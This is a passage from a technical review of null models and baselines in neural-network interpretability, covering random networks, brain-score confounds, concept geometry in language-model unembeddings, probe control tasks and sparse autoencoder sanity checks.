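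Images with more dots usually also have a larger total dot area, so the usual test for such units has to rule out simpler explanations than number. Researchers therefore use three sets of images. The first has dots of random size, the second has dots with constant total area and density, and the third has various shapes spread over a constant area. A unit counts as number-selective if the number of dots significantly affects its activity (p < 0.01) and the image set has no significant effect, either alone or in combination with the number.

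*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) applied this test to an untrained network, using seven images for each combination of number and set, 336 in all. In the last convolutional layer, 12.8% of the units passed, more than the 9.6% reported for the same architecture after training on object recognition. Both percentages fell as Zhang and Wu added images. In the trained network, about 2% of units passed with 20 images per combination and none with 80. They concluded that the number units resulted from testing tens of thousands of units with too few images.

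Sampling noise is not a good explanation, however. A unit that responded to neither number nor image set would pass about 1% of the time (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99), regardless of the number of images or units. That is far below 12.8%, and adding images would not reduce it to zero.

The second half of the criterion explains the pattern better, because a nonsignificant result counts as proof that the image set has no effect. Suppose a unit's average activity differs between two image sets by 0.2 standard deviations. With seven images per combination, each set has 112 images and the difference is 1.5 standard errors, which isn't significant, so the unit passes. With 80 images per combination, the same difference is 5 standard errors, and the unit fails. The untrained units probably do respond to the number of dots, but they also respond to the dots' appearance, so they don't represent number in the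 abstract sense the criterion was meant to capture.

Zhang and Wu also trained a network to classify images by the number of dots. In that network, 68.4% of units met the criterion with seven images per combination, and about 60% still met it with 100. The criterion can therefore detect units whose responses don't depend on the dots' appearance, at least when the test images resemble the training images.

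Even so, the count of number-selective units is a poor guide to whether a network can judge number. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, tested trained networks on 16,000 images of everyday objects. A network trained only to classify number had 19 selective units out of 37,632, while one trained only to recognise objects had 147. Yet only the first network could judge number fairly well. They also discuss a similar result from Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*. Chapalain and colleagues could decode number from an object-recognition network better after leaving out the number-selective units. The information was apparently spread across many units, none of which had to prefer a particular number.

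### Units that prefer faces

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for units in a randomly initialised AlexNet that respond more to faces than to other things. They used greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, and matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if its response to faces was significantly higher at p < 0.001, with no correction for the number of units.

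On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer met this criterion, or 0.58%. With a two-sided test, chance would produce a preference for faces in about 0.05% of units, or 22. The share was 0.008% in the first layer and 0.047% in the second, which chance could explain, but it rose to 0.49% in the third. The effect seems to require several layers of random weights.

Baek and colleagues checked whether the units responded to parts of faces, such as the texture of skin or the outline of an eye. The units responded much less to scrambled faces and to images that kept only the local texture of a face. They also preferred faces to non-face images when tested on unused faces from the original collection and on faces from three other sources. The same networks contained units that preferred other objects, which suggests that faces aren't special. A large collection of random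 functions is likely to include some that prefer almost any category.

Two studies found no robust face units in untrained networks. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, selected candidate units with one set of images, then tested them on two other sets with different colours and backgrounds. In the last stage of eight trained networks, the candidate units kept their preference for faces, but in an untrained network they did not. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, examined 20 untrained networks spanning four architectures, and none met their criterion for selectivity to faces, bodies and scenes.

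Dipani and Ratan Murty required a t statistic above 7, far stricter than Baek and colleagues' threshold, so weakly selective units could have existed without passing. With a threshold of 3, they found some, but the preference didn't consistently carry over to new images. This failure to carry over is the more serious problem for the claim about faces. Testing with new faces alone is only a partial check, because a unit may have passed the first time by responding weakly to the particular objects it was compared with. Janini and Cichy's test sets replaced the other categories as well.

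The studies are compatible if random networks contain units that respond slightly more strongly to a particular set of face images than to a particular set of other images. Training seems necessary for that difference to persist with different image sets.

### Brain scores from sentence length

Neuroscientists compare language models with the brain by recording people's brain activity while they read or listen, then fitting a regression that predicts the recordings from a model's activations for the same text. The regression's accuracy on held-out text is the model's "brain score". Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in *The neural architecture of language* (2021) and found that even untrained transformers predicted brain activity well. This led to speculation that the transformer architecture itself makes a model's computations more like the brain's.

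Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three datasets, concentrating on one in which people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. They found that earlier studies had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. This was a problem because brain scans taken close together in time tend to resemble each other, whatever the person is reading. Features that encoded only which scans were neighbours in the same passage, and nothing about the language, predicted the recordings better than the trained language model GPT2-XL did.

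Feghhi and colleagues therefore kept each passage whole. An untrained GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity, so they compared it with two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage. In the dataset's two experiments, these features accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the variance that the untrained model explained. Adding the model's activations to them didn't significantly improve the prediction for any voxel after correction for multiple comparisons.

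Sentence length gets into the activations through the network's nonlinearity, a function called GELU that reduces most negative inputs to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its output averages about 0.28. As a result, every token's vector contains the same fixed component, μ, plus a part r that depends on the token. Feghhi and colleagues added up the vectors for all n tokens in a sentence, which gives

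nμ + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

The first term, the fixed component, grows in proportion to n. The sum of the token-specific parts grows only with √n if they are roughly independent. Doubling a sentence's length then doubles the fixed component but increases the token-specific sum by about 41%, so a regression can easily estimate the length.

An untrained model's vectors encode a sentence's position through the position embeddings. These are random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences at the same point in different passages get similar vectors.

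Earlier analyses of this dataset used only the vector of each sentence's last token. The argument about adding up μ doesn't apply to that vector, but the token's position embedding still depends on how many tokens came before it, which probably gives the regression similar information.

Training did improve the predictions. Length and position accounted for only 39% and 61% of the variance that the trained GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. Adding word vectors that stay the same in every context raised this to 81% and 90%. Most of what training added was therefore information about individual words rather than context. Feghhi and colleagues caution that the gap between simple and complex features might be larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

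In the second dataset, recorded with electrodes on the surface of the brain, the position of each word in its sentence accounted for the untrained model's score and 82% of the trained model's. In the third, even the trained model did no better than chance when no story was split between the training and test data.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) extends the doubt to trained models. It reports that transformers predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But how well each layer predicted brain activity did not follow how well the layer's own activity fitted accounts based on prediction or compression, so good brain scores were weak evidence that models and brains compute in the same way.

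### Telling the cases apart

The untrained GPT2-XL does encode sentence length, so its brain score is not a false positive. Feghhi and colleagues added simple properties of the input to the same regression and showed that it was a mistake to attribute the score to brain-like computation. A similar check would help with the number units. Researchers could predict each unit's activity from the total area, size and spacing of the dots, then test whether adding the number of dots improves the prediction.

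Curvature is one property to check in face units. Janini and Cichy found that face units in trained networks also prefer curved textures and objects to angular ones. An untrained unit that merely prefers curves could therefore look face-selective on some sets of images.

No single property of this kind could explain modular addition. Given only one of the two numbers, all 199 answers are equally likely, so a property that depends on one number alone would leave accuracy at 0.5%.

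Changing the architecture or the starting weights can show which part of the design a result depends on. Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value, and the number of face units hardly changed. Brain scores are more sensitive to the starting weights. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, found that a model's score fell to about zero when they drew all its weights from a normal distribution. GPT-2's standard initialisation isn't fully random, because it sets the scaling weights in the normalisation steps to 1. Randomising these too may disrupt the signals that carry length and position. A probe for sentence length could test this, since it should do badly on the fully random model if this explanation is right.

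Another useful test is whether the network can use the structure in a task. Zhong and Andreas's result passes by design, because they measure accuracy on the task itself. Baek and colleagues report that their face units enabled an untrained network to detect faces, but random features can fail at harder tasks. *Challenging the Classical View* trained a classifier on an untrained network's features to recognise facial expressions from two angles, then tested it on a third angle, where it was right about 16% of the time, close to chance.

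## Concept geometry that appears in random vectors, and nulls that match the data's statistics

A language model's unembedding holds one vector for each token, and a token is more probable when its vector lines up more closely with the final activations. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported a simple geometry in these vectors. The direction for a general concept such as "animal" is at right angles to the direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals. The members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a simplex (a triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent). Critics then found the same shapes in nonsense categories and in random vectors.

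### Why the angles should be right angles

The prediction comes from requiring that a vector promote one concept without disturbing others. If λ is the list of final activations and γ(y) is the vector for token y, the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Adding a vector ℓ to the activations changes the log ratio of the probabilities of tokens y₁ and y₀ by ℓ · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). A vector for "animal" should raise the probability of animal words relative to other words without changing the relative probability of "dog" and "parrot". Its dot product with γ(y) should therefore be the same positive value b for every animal word and zero for every other word. Park and colleagues scale the vector so that its squared length is also b.

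They prove that if such vectors exist for a parent category w and a child category z, then

ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it.

Angles depend on the choice of coordinates. We could stretch the unembedding space in one direction and shrink the activations to compensate, which would change the angles but none of the model's predictions. Park and colleagues fix the coordinates by whitening:

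g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

This subtracts the average vector and rescales the results so that the vocabulary has a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions.

They tested the prediction on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional vectors. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words, from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They estimated each category's vector by linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the category's words have similar values, well separated from those of other words. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero across the hierarchy. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

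### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran Park and colleagues' code on categories that should not have this geometry (*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ICLR 2025 blog track). One set had five categories, each with about 100 unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The plots showed the same right angles and simplices for these categories, and also for the animal categories when the unembedding was random and untrained. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

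They are right about simplices. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. A few random points in 2,048 dimensions will practically never fall in such special positions, so almost any set of categories forms a simplex.

The plots of nonsense categories also look convincing because the words in them helped to define the axes. As with the crude probe for food words, averaging k random word vectors in d dimensions gives a direction that separates those words from all others. Here the separation is about √(d/k) standard deviations, or 4.5 for 100 words in 2,048 dimensions. The plots contain no new words, but any added to the nonsense category would fall among the words outside it.

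Another of the post's examples is less persuasive. Golechha and colleagues plotted words for joy against an axis for sadness, found them scattered around zero, and objected that opposites should point in opposite directions. Park replied in a forum comment that the plot didn't use an estimated vector for joy. With vectors for both, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22. Cosines between random directions in 2,048 dimensions average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.022, so joy and sadness are clearly not at right angles. They share a component, as the theory predicts for two members of the category "emotion". But Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the next version of the paper added them.

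### What whitening does to a small vocabulary

Golechha and colleagues blame whitening, and for a vocabulary with no more tokens than dimensions they can prove it. Put n independent vectors into the columns of a d × n matrix X, with n at most d, and leave out the centring for now. The covariance is C = XXᵀ/n. Where the vectors have no variance, C has no inverse, so we use the pseudo-inverse, written C⁺, which ignores those directions. After whitening, the table of all inner products is

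XᵀC⁺X = n Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺X = nI

The middle expression is n times a projection onto the space spanned by the rows of X. With n independent columns, that space has all n dimensions, so the projection is the identity matrix I. Every whitened vector has squared length n and is exactly perpendicular to every other one. This result doesn't depend on the original vectors' values, so it is the same for trained and random unembeddings.

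Centring removes one dimension, because the centred vectors sum to zero. The table of inner products becomes nI − J, where J is a matrix of ones. Every vector now has squared length n − 1 and every pair has inner product −1, so all pairs are √(2n) apart and the points form a regular simplex. The cosine between any two vectors is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.2 for six tokens and almost zero for thousands.

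Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six letters. They label a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", then give the bleggs the individual labels "lant", "nant" and "blip". If the whitened letters have length 1 and are perpendicular, the vector for "blegg" is the average of the vectors for a, b and c. Its inner products with "lant" and with itself are both 1/3, so it is exactly perpendicular to "lant" minus "blegg", even though the words mean nothing. Centring doesn't change this, because it lowers both inner products by the same amount.

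The proof fails for Gemma, which has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, because the projection has only d dimensions and so can't be the n × n identity. If all whitened tokens have the same length, the squared cosines between one token and all the others must add up to n/d − 1. This sum is zero when n equals d, which makes every angle a right angle, but it is 124 for Gemma. If the 124 were spread evenly over the vocabulary, the typical cosine would be 0.022, the same as for random vectors. But the spread can be uneven. A token could have a cosine of 0.5 with 200 related tokens, which would account for only 50 of the 124. Whitening therefore makes the average pair of tokens nearly perpendicular but still allows words with related meanings to cluster.

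We can also count how much whitening removes. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) shows that when n exceeds d, specifying the inner products takes nd − d(d − 1)/2 numbers before whitening and at most d(n − d) afterwards. When n = d, nothing is left. For Gemma, the count falls from about 522 million to 520 million, or 0.4%. The lost numbers describe the covariance, which may matter more than this percentage suggests, but the whitened vectors still contain a great deal that training could have put there.

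### A parent that contains its child

Set inclusion better explains the right angles in random vectors. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so the estimates for "mammal" and "animal" use some of the same vectors.

Suppose a parent category has m words and its child consists of k of them. Give every word an independent random vector with mean zero and average squared length s², and estimate each category by averaging its words. Call the averages p for the parent and c for the child. Different words have an inner product of zero on average, so only the products of a word with itself contribute:

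p · p averages m s² / m² = s²/m

c · p averages k s² / (k m) = s²/m

The two are equal, so p · (c − p) averages zero for any k and m. In 2,048 dimensions the cosine is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.022. The derivation doesn't require n ≤ d or whitening, though whitening makes real vectors a little more like the random ones the derivation assumes.

Park and colleagues gave a version of this derivation and confirmed it by shuffling the unembedding, so that each word received some other word's vector. A child category might then contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent might add those for "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Shuffling keeps the same vectors, with the same lengths and covariance, and keeps the nesting of categories. It removes only the connection between vectors and meanings, which makes it a better-matched null than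 newly drawn random vectors. The cosines for the shuffled vectors were close to zero, as they were for the real ones, so the original result was not evidence that meaning produces the right angles.

To remove the confound, Park and colleagues estimated each category from a random 70% of its words, chosen independently for parent and child. A word in the child's sample now has only a 70% chance of being in the parent's. The average of c · p is still s²/m, but p · p rises to s²/(0.7m) because the parent's average uses fewer words. The expected cosine for random vectors is then about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. In the experiment, the cosine fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors and stayed close to zero for the real ones.

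A second new baseline replaced the true parent with a randomly selected category, which moved the cosine far from zero. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that high dimensionality doesn't explain the right angles. The argument is weak, because random vectors would behave the same way. If the child vector c and the randomly selected parent vector p are perpendicular, then (c − p) · p equals −p · p. If they also have equal length, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71.

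### What the better baselines left standing

The strongest surviving evidence comes from words that Park and colleagues did not use to estimate the category vectors. They projected these held-out words onto their category's vector, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. With shuffled vectors, held-out members also scored close to 0. Neither set inclusion nor high dimensionality can explain the high scores of held-out members. But near-duplicates may explain some of the result, because the word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so "dog" could be used to estimate a vector and "Dogs" to test it. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would remove this doubt.

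Sibling categories also passed. The real vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a substantial positive cosine, while shuffled vectors for siblings are nearly perpendicular. Since siblings don't have to share any words, set inclusion doesn't explain the difference.

Park and colleagues also report that adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. These figures follow directly from dot products between unembedding vectors, so they are another measure of the geometry, not a test of the rest of the network. They also come from whole categories and have no shuffled baseline. With random vectors, the unwanted change would average zero too, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The intended change would be about 4.5 for two categories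 of 200 words each, and about 9 for two categories of 50, the smallest size allowed. Random vectors could not easily produce the 14.4 that Park and colleagues report for "scientist" and "contestant", but the 5.1 for plants and animals is hard to judge without a baseline.

The right angles survived the 70% split, but this may show only that words in the same category share a direction. Suppose we put three real categories of equal size, say dogs, tools and diseases, under a made-up parent. The parent's average, p, is the mean of the three children's averages, so if c is a child's average, p · (c − p) adds up to exactly zero over the three children, whatever their vectors are. If the children's averages are also roughly perpendicular to one another, it is near zero for each child. A 70% sample hardly changes this, because most samples of dog words have nearly the same average. With 50 words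 per category and a cosine of 0.25 between words in the same category, the expected cosine for the right-angle test is about −0.02, compared with −0.19 for shuffled words. A nonsense hierarchy built from meaningful categories should therefore pass almost as well as WordNet. Neither of Park and colleagues' baselines covers this case. Testing such a hierarchy would show whether the right angles depend on the hierarchy or only on the clusters at its lower levels.

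The result also depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues only centred the vectors, the cosines were no longer close to zero. They have a theoretical reason for preferring the whitened coordinates, but *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found no practical benefit from the directions that define them. It tested whether these directions help carry concepts between languages, in 17 models and four language pairs. The model's own directions worked no measurably better than randomised ones with the same spectrum, meaning the same amount of variance along each direction.

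### Word statistics as a null

A random unembedding has nothing learned from training. A more demanding null keeps one simple statistic that a model could have learned from its training data. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses a null that keeps only how often words appear near each other.

For each pair of words, they compared the actual rate of co-occurrence with the rate expected if the words were independent. Words that are closer in WordNet co-occur more, and the excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. For a taxonomy of organisms, the fitted curve was

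f(distance) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance)

This gives 0.57 for words one step apart and 0.17 for words two steps apart. Nava and Wyart treated these values as inner products and worked out the vectors that would produce them. They proved that, on a regular tree, the main directions of variation separate large branches first (plants from animals) and finer ones later (birds from fish). Word vectors from word2vec, an older method that learns from co-occurrence, and the unembedding of Gemma 2B both matched this pattern much better than vectors with shuffled labels did.

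They then applied Park and colleagues' right-angle test, with the 70% samples, to vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The cosines were again close to zero. A small example helps show why. If the parent category contains the words "animal", "bird" and "fish" and the child contains only "bird", the fitted curve gives a cosine of about −0.04. Nava and Wyart likewise found that the angles are not exactly right angles even in their noiseless model.

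The model behind these vectors has no layers and no context, and its task doesn't require changing one concept while leaving others alone. Right angles between concepts are therefore poor evidence that a language model arranges them to allow such changes. The right angles can still be learned structure, because the language model had to learn the co-occurrences from text. Language models may also have further structure that this null lacks, since the theory doesn't cover how transformers train and the tests leave out ambiguous words.

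Geometry is also only one kind of evidence about hierarchy. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They study earlier layers instead. They also distinguish between testing whether a method can recover and steer a parent relation and a stronger causal test, which checks whether an edit to one concept fits the rest of the hierarchy.

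### Surrogate recordings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same problem before language model researchers did. When they record from many neurons at once and summarise the activity in a few dimensions, the summary often traces a smooth curve. In the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for a target, this curve rotates. Some researchers took the rotation as a sign of how the cortex generates movement, but the summary will tend to curve round anyway if each neuron's activity rises and falls smoothly and different neurons peak at different times.

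Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, proposed comparing such findings with surrogate data, which are artificial recordings that share the simple statistics of the real ones. The recordings form a three-way table Z, with an entry for each time t, neuron k and experimental condition c. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, which uses the method, defines three covariances after subtracting the means. The one across times is

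Σᵀ_ij = Σ_k Σ_c Z_ikc Z_jkc

and the ones across neurons and across conditions have the same form. The covariance across times describes how smooth the activity is, the one across neurons describes which neurons are active together, and the one across conditions describes which conditions produce similar activity.

The method then looks for the probability distribution that matches the chosen means and covariances on average and has the highest entropy, meaning the least additional structure. Researchers draw many surrogates from this distribution and run their whole analysis on each one. They can match only the covariance across times, then add the covariance across neurons, and then the covariance across conditions. If an effect is stronger in the real data than in the first kind of surrogate but not the second, correlations between neurons are enough to explain it.

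Elsayed and Cunningham found that rotations in the motor cortex during reaching were stronger than in surrogates that kept all three covariances, so smoothness and ordinary correlations don't fully account for the rotations. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applied the same test to people with paralysis as they spoke, to check whether rotations there would be surprising given the smoothness of the data.

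The result can also depend on how many neurons the researchers record. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared rotations in neurons with rotations in muscle activity and limb movement, which had far fewer signals. The neural rotations were significant when tested against 1,000 surrogates, but not when the researchers kept only as many neurons as there were muscle or movement signals. A nonsignificant result for muscles would therefore have meant little, so the researchers instead compared the muscles with equally small random groups of neurons.

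### Matching too little and matching too much

A null that matches too few of the data's statistics can make trivial structure look like a finding. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* tests whether the brain represents a choice in the same way from one moment to the next. Two simple properties could make a representation look stable. If the neurons are so strongly correlated that their activity has only one dimension, the representation can't change. If each neuron's activity changes slowly, the representation has no time to change within a trial. Shuffling time points or task conditions preserves one of these properties and destroys the other, so the real data could look more stable than either shuffle just because they have both properties. The researchers therefore generated surrogate data that kept both.

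If a null preserves the property being tested, the data can't differ from it on that property. Suppose someone builds a null by applying the same random rotation to all of Gemma's 2,048-dimensional unembedding vectors. The rotation changes the numbers in every vector but preserves all lengths and angles, so every cosine in the right-angle test stays exactly the same. A similar problem arises with brain data. The covariance across neurons determines how many dimensions the activity occupies, so surrogates that keep that covariance can't show that the activity occupies unusually few.

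The nulls for Park and colleagues' test range between these extremes. The cosine for the made-up parents is the estimate from the example with dogs, tools and diseases.

| Null | What it keeps | Cosine in the right-angle test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random category as parent | Trained vectors and real categories | Far below zero |
| Shuffled words, whole categories | All vectors and the nesting of categories | Close to zero |
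| Shuffled words, 70% samples | All vectors and partial overlap | About −0.2 |
| Real categories under made-up parents, 70% samples | Clusters of related words | About −0.02 (expected) |
| Vectors built from co-occurrence, 70% samples | How often words appear together | Close to zero |
| Random rotation of all vectors | Every length and angle | Same as the trained model |

Whether a null matches too much depends on the claim. Vectors built from co-occurrence are a good null for the claim that a language model arranges concepts so that it can change them independently, because they aren't built for that purpose. They would be a bad null for the claim that training makes the geometry reflect meaning, since co-occurrence carries much of that meaning. Shuffled words with 70% samples suit that claim better. The scale-matched Pythia networks suit claims about how training arranges the weights,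 but not claims about the weights' size.

To build a null, researchers can list the simpler properties that might produce the score, keep those, and randomise the property in the claim. They can check the null on artificial data before relying on it. For the right-angle test, one artificial vocabulary could have clusters of related words but no hierarchy above them, and a second could have a hierarchy built in. A suitable null should score about the same as the first vocabulary and clearly differently from the second. If both vocabularies score about the same as the null, the null may have kept the hierarchy, or the score may be unable to detect it. If both differ from the null, the clusters alone produce a difference, and the null needs to keep them too.

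## Randomising the labels or the analysis tool instead of the network

If a probe scores well on a random network, the network may have preserved information about the input words, or the probe may be flexible enough to learn almost any labels. To distinguish these explanations, researchers keep the trained network and randomise something else, such as the labels or part of the analysis tool.

### Random labels for each word

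The simplest version shuffles the labels among the examples. This can reveal leaks between the training and test data, but it is a poor test of a probe's flexibility, because no probe can predict random labels for examples it hasn't seen. The shuffled-label probes on the molecule generator would have scored at chance however flexible they were.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made the random labels learnable. In their control task for parts of speech, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. "Dog" might always be a preposition. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences, but only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They then defined

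selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs. On its first layer, a linear probe identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could also memorise an arbitrary tag for most words. Using a smaller hidden layer made such probes more selective, but dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not.

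Low selectivity shows that the probe could have got its 97.3% by memorising, not that it did. The linear probe's result is better evidence that ELMo makes parts of speech easy to read, since that probe did just as well on the real tags with much less ability to memorise.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity rose to 31.4 because its accuracy on the random tags fell further. This could mean that the second layer represents parts of speech better, or just that it makes individual words harder to recognise.

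A selective probe can still be relying on structure that comes from the input rather than from training. ELMo builds its word vectors from spelling, so even with random weights, words ending in "-ing" would probably get similar activations. Real tags would then be easier to learn than random ones, even though the network is untrained. The control task tests whether the probe is memorising words, but a random network is still needed to test what training added.

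### How much information there is, and how easily a probe can reach it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to preferring weak probes at all. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. A probe's average loss in bits can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss never overestimates the information the representation carries about the tag. The lower the loss, the closer the estimate gets to the true value. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can build, and a probe that can't learn the control task is a worse probe.

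The same theory limits what the estimate can show about training. A network computes R from the sentence S, so R can't contain more information about the tag than S does:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The two sides are equal if different sentences always get different activations, which nearly always holds for a random network. A random network's activations can therefore contain as much information as a trained network's, and neither can contain more than the text. The objection is correct if the question is how much information the activations contain. But most people who probe a network want to know what information training made easier to use, and mutual information doesn't measure that.

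Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure of ease in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Imagine that two people both have the activations but only one has the labels, and that person has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In one version, the sender splits the labels into blocks. With K possible labels, the first n₁ cost log₂ K bits each. Both people then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and refit it after each block. The total is

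L = n₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(correct label)

where the sum runs over all later labels and p comes from the probe fitted to the earlier blocks.

Suppose we have 1,000 sentences with two possible labels, split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.9 in the third, the total is 100 + 97 + 91 = 288 bits. If a probe on another network's activations gives it only 0.55 and 0.8, the total is 100 + 259 + 193 = 552 bits. The two probes could still be equally accurate once fitted to all 1,000 sentences.

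Description length captures a difference that Zhang and Bowman could see only by varying the amount of training data for the probe. For a flexible probe on ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov found that accuracy on real and random tags differed by about six points, but the random tags took about five times as many bits to encode. Description length also separated trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy did and depended less on the choice of probe.

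### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

SAEs have far more adjustable weights than most probes, so their flexibility is an even greater concern. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept either the encoder or the decoder random and trained the other as usual on activations from trained language models.

In their frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder directions stay random and only the encoder is trained. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder stays random and the decoder is trained. They compared all three with fully trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B.

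They used three main tests. For interpretability, they ran the detection test on 200 latents, with GPT-4o-mini writing and checking the descriptions. For sparse probing, they picked the latent that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and classified new texts with that latent alone. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

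The best baselines came close to the trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The table gives the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK, a variant of the TopK SAE that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens.

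| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but was much worse at causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across all models and baselines, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds per SAE, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons. The gap between the probing scores of 0.721 and 0.692 would have had to be about 0.04 to reach significance.

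Some of the ties on causal editing also mean little. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. On Gemma's layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. The trained SAE was barely better than no edit, so a baseline could nearly match it without changing any facts.

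### What the frozen parts leave free

Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and neither uses the decoder directly. A frozen decoder is therefore a weak null for these tests, because the encoder is still fully trained.

The frozen encoder is a better null for them, and its scores were clearly lower. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. On one-latent probing, its gain over chance was 0.138, which is still more than 60% of the trained SAE's 0.221, even though the inputs to its latents are random projections. An SAE on Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents to choose from, so some will separate almost any two groups of texts reasonably well.

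The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. If r is a latent's random starting direction, the constraint allows

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so the latent's direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any latent. This is true, but a latent doesn't have to match a feature exactly to be useful for editing it.

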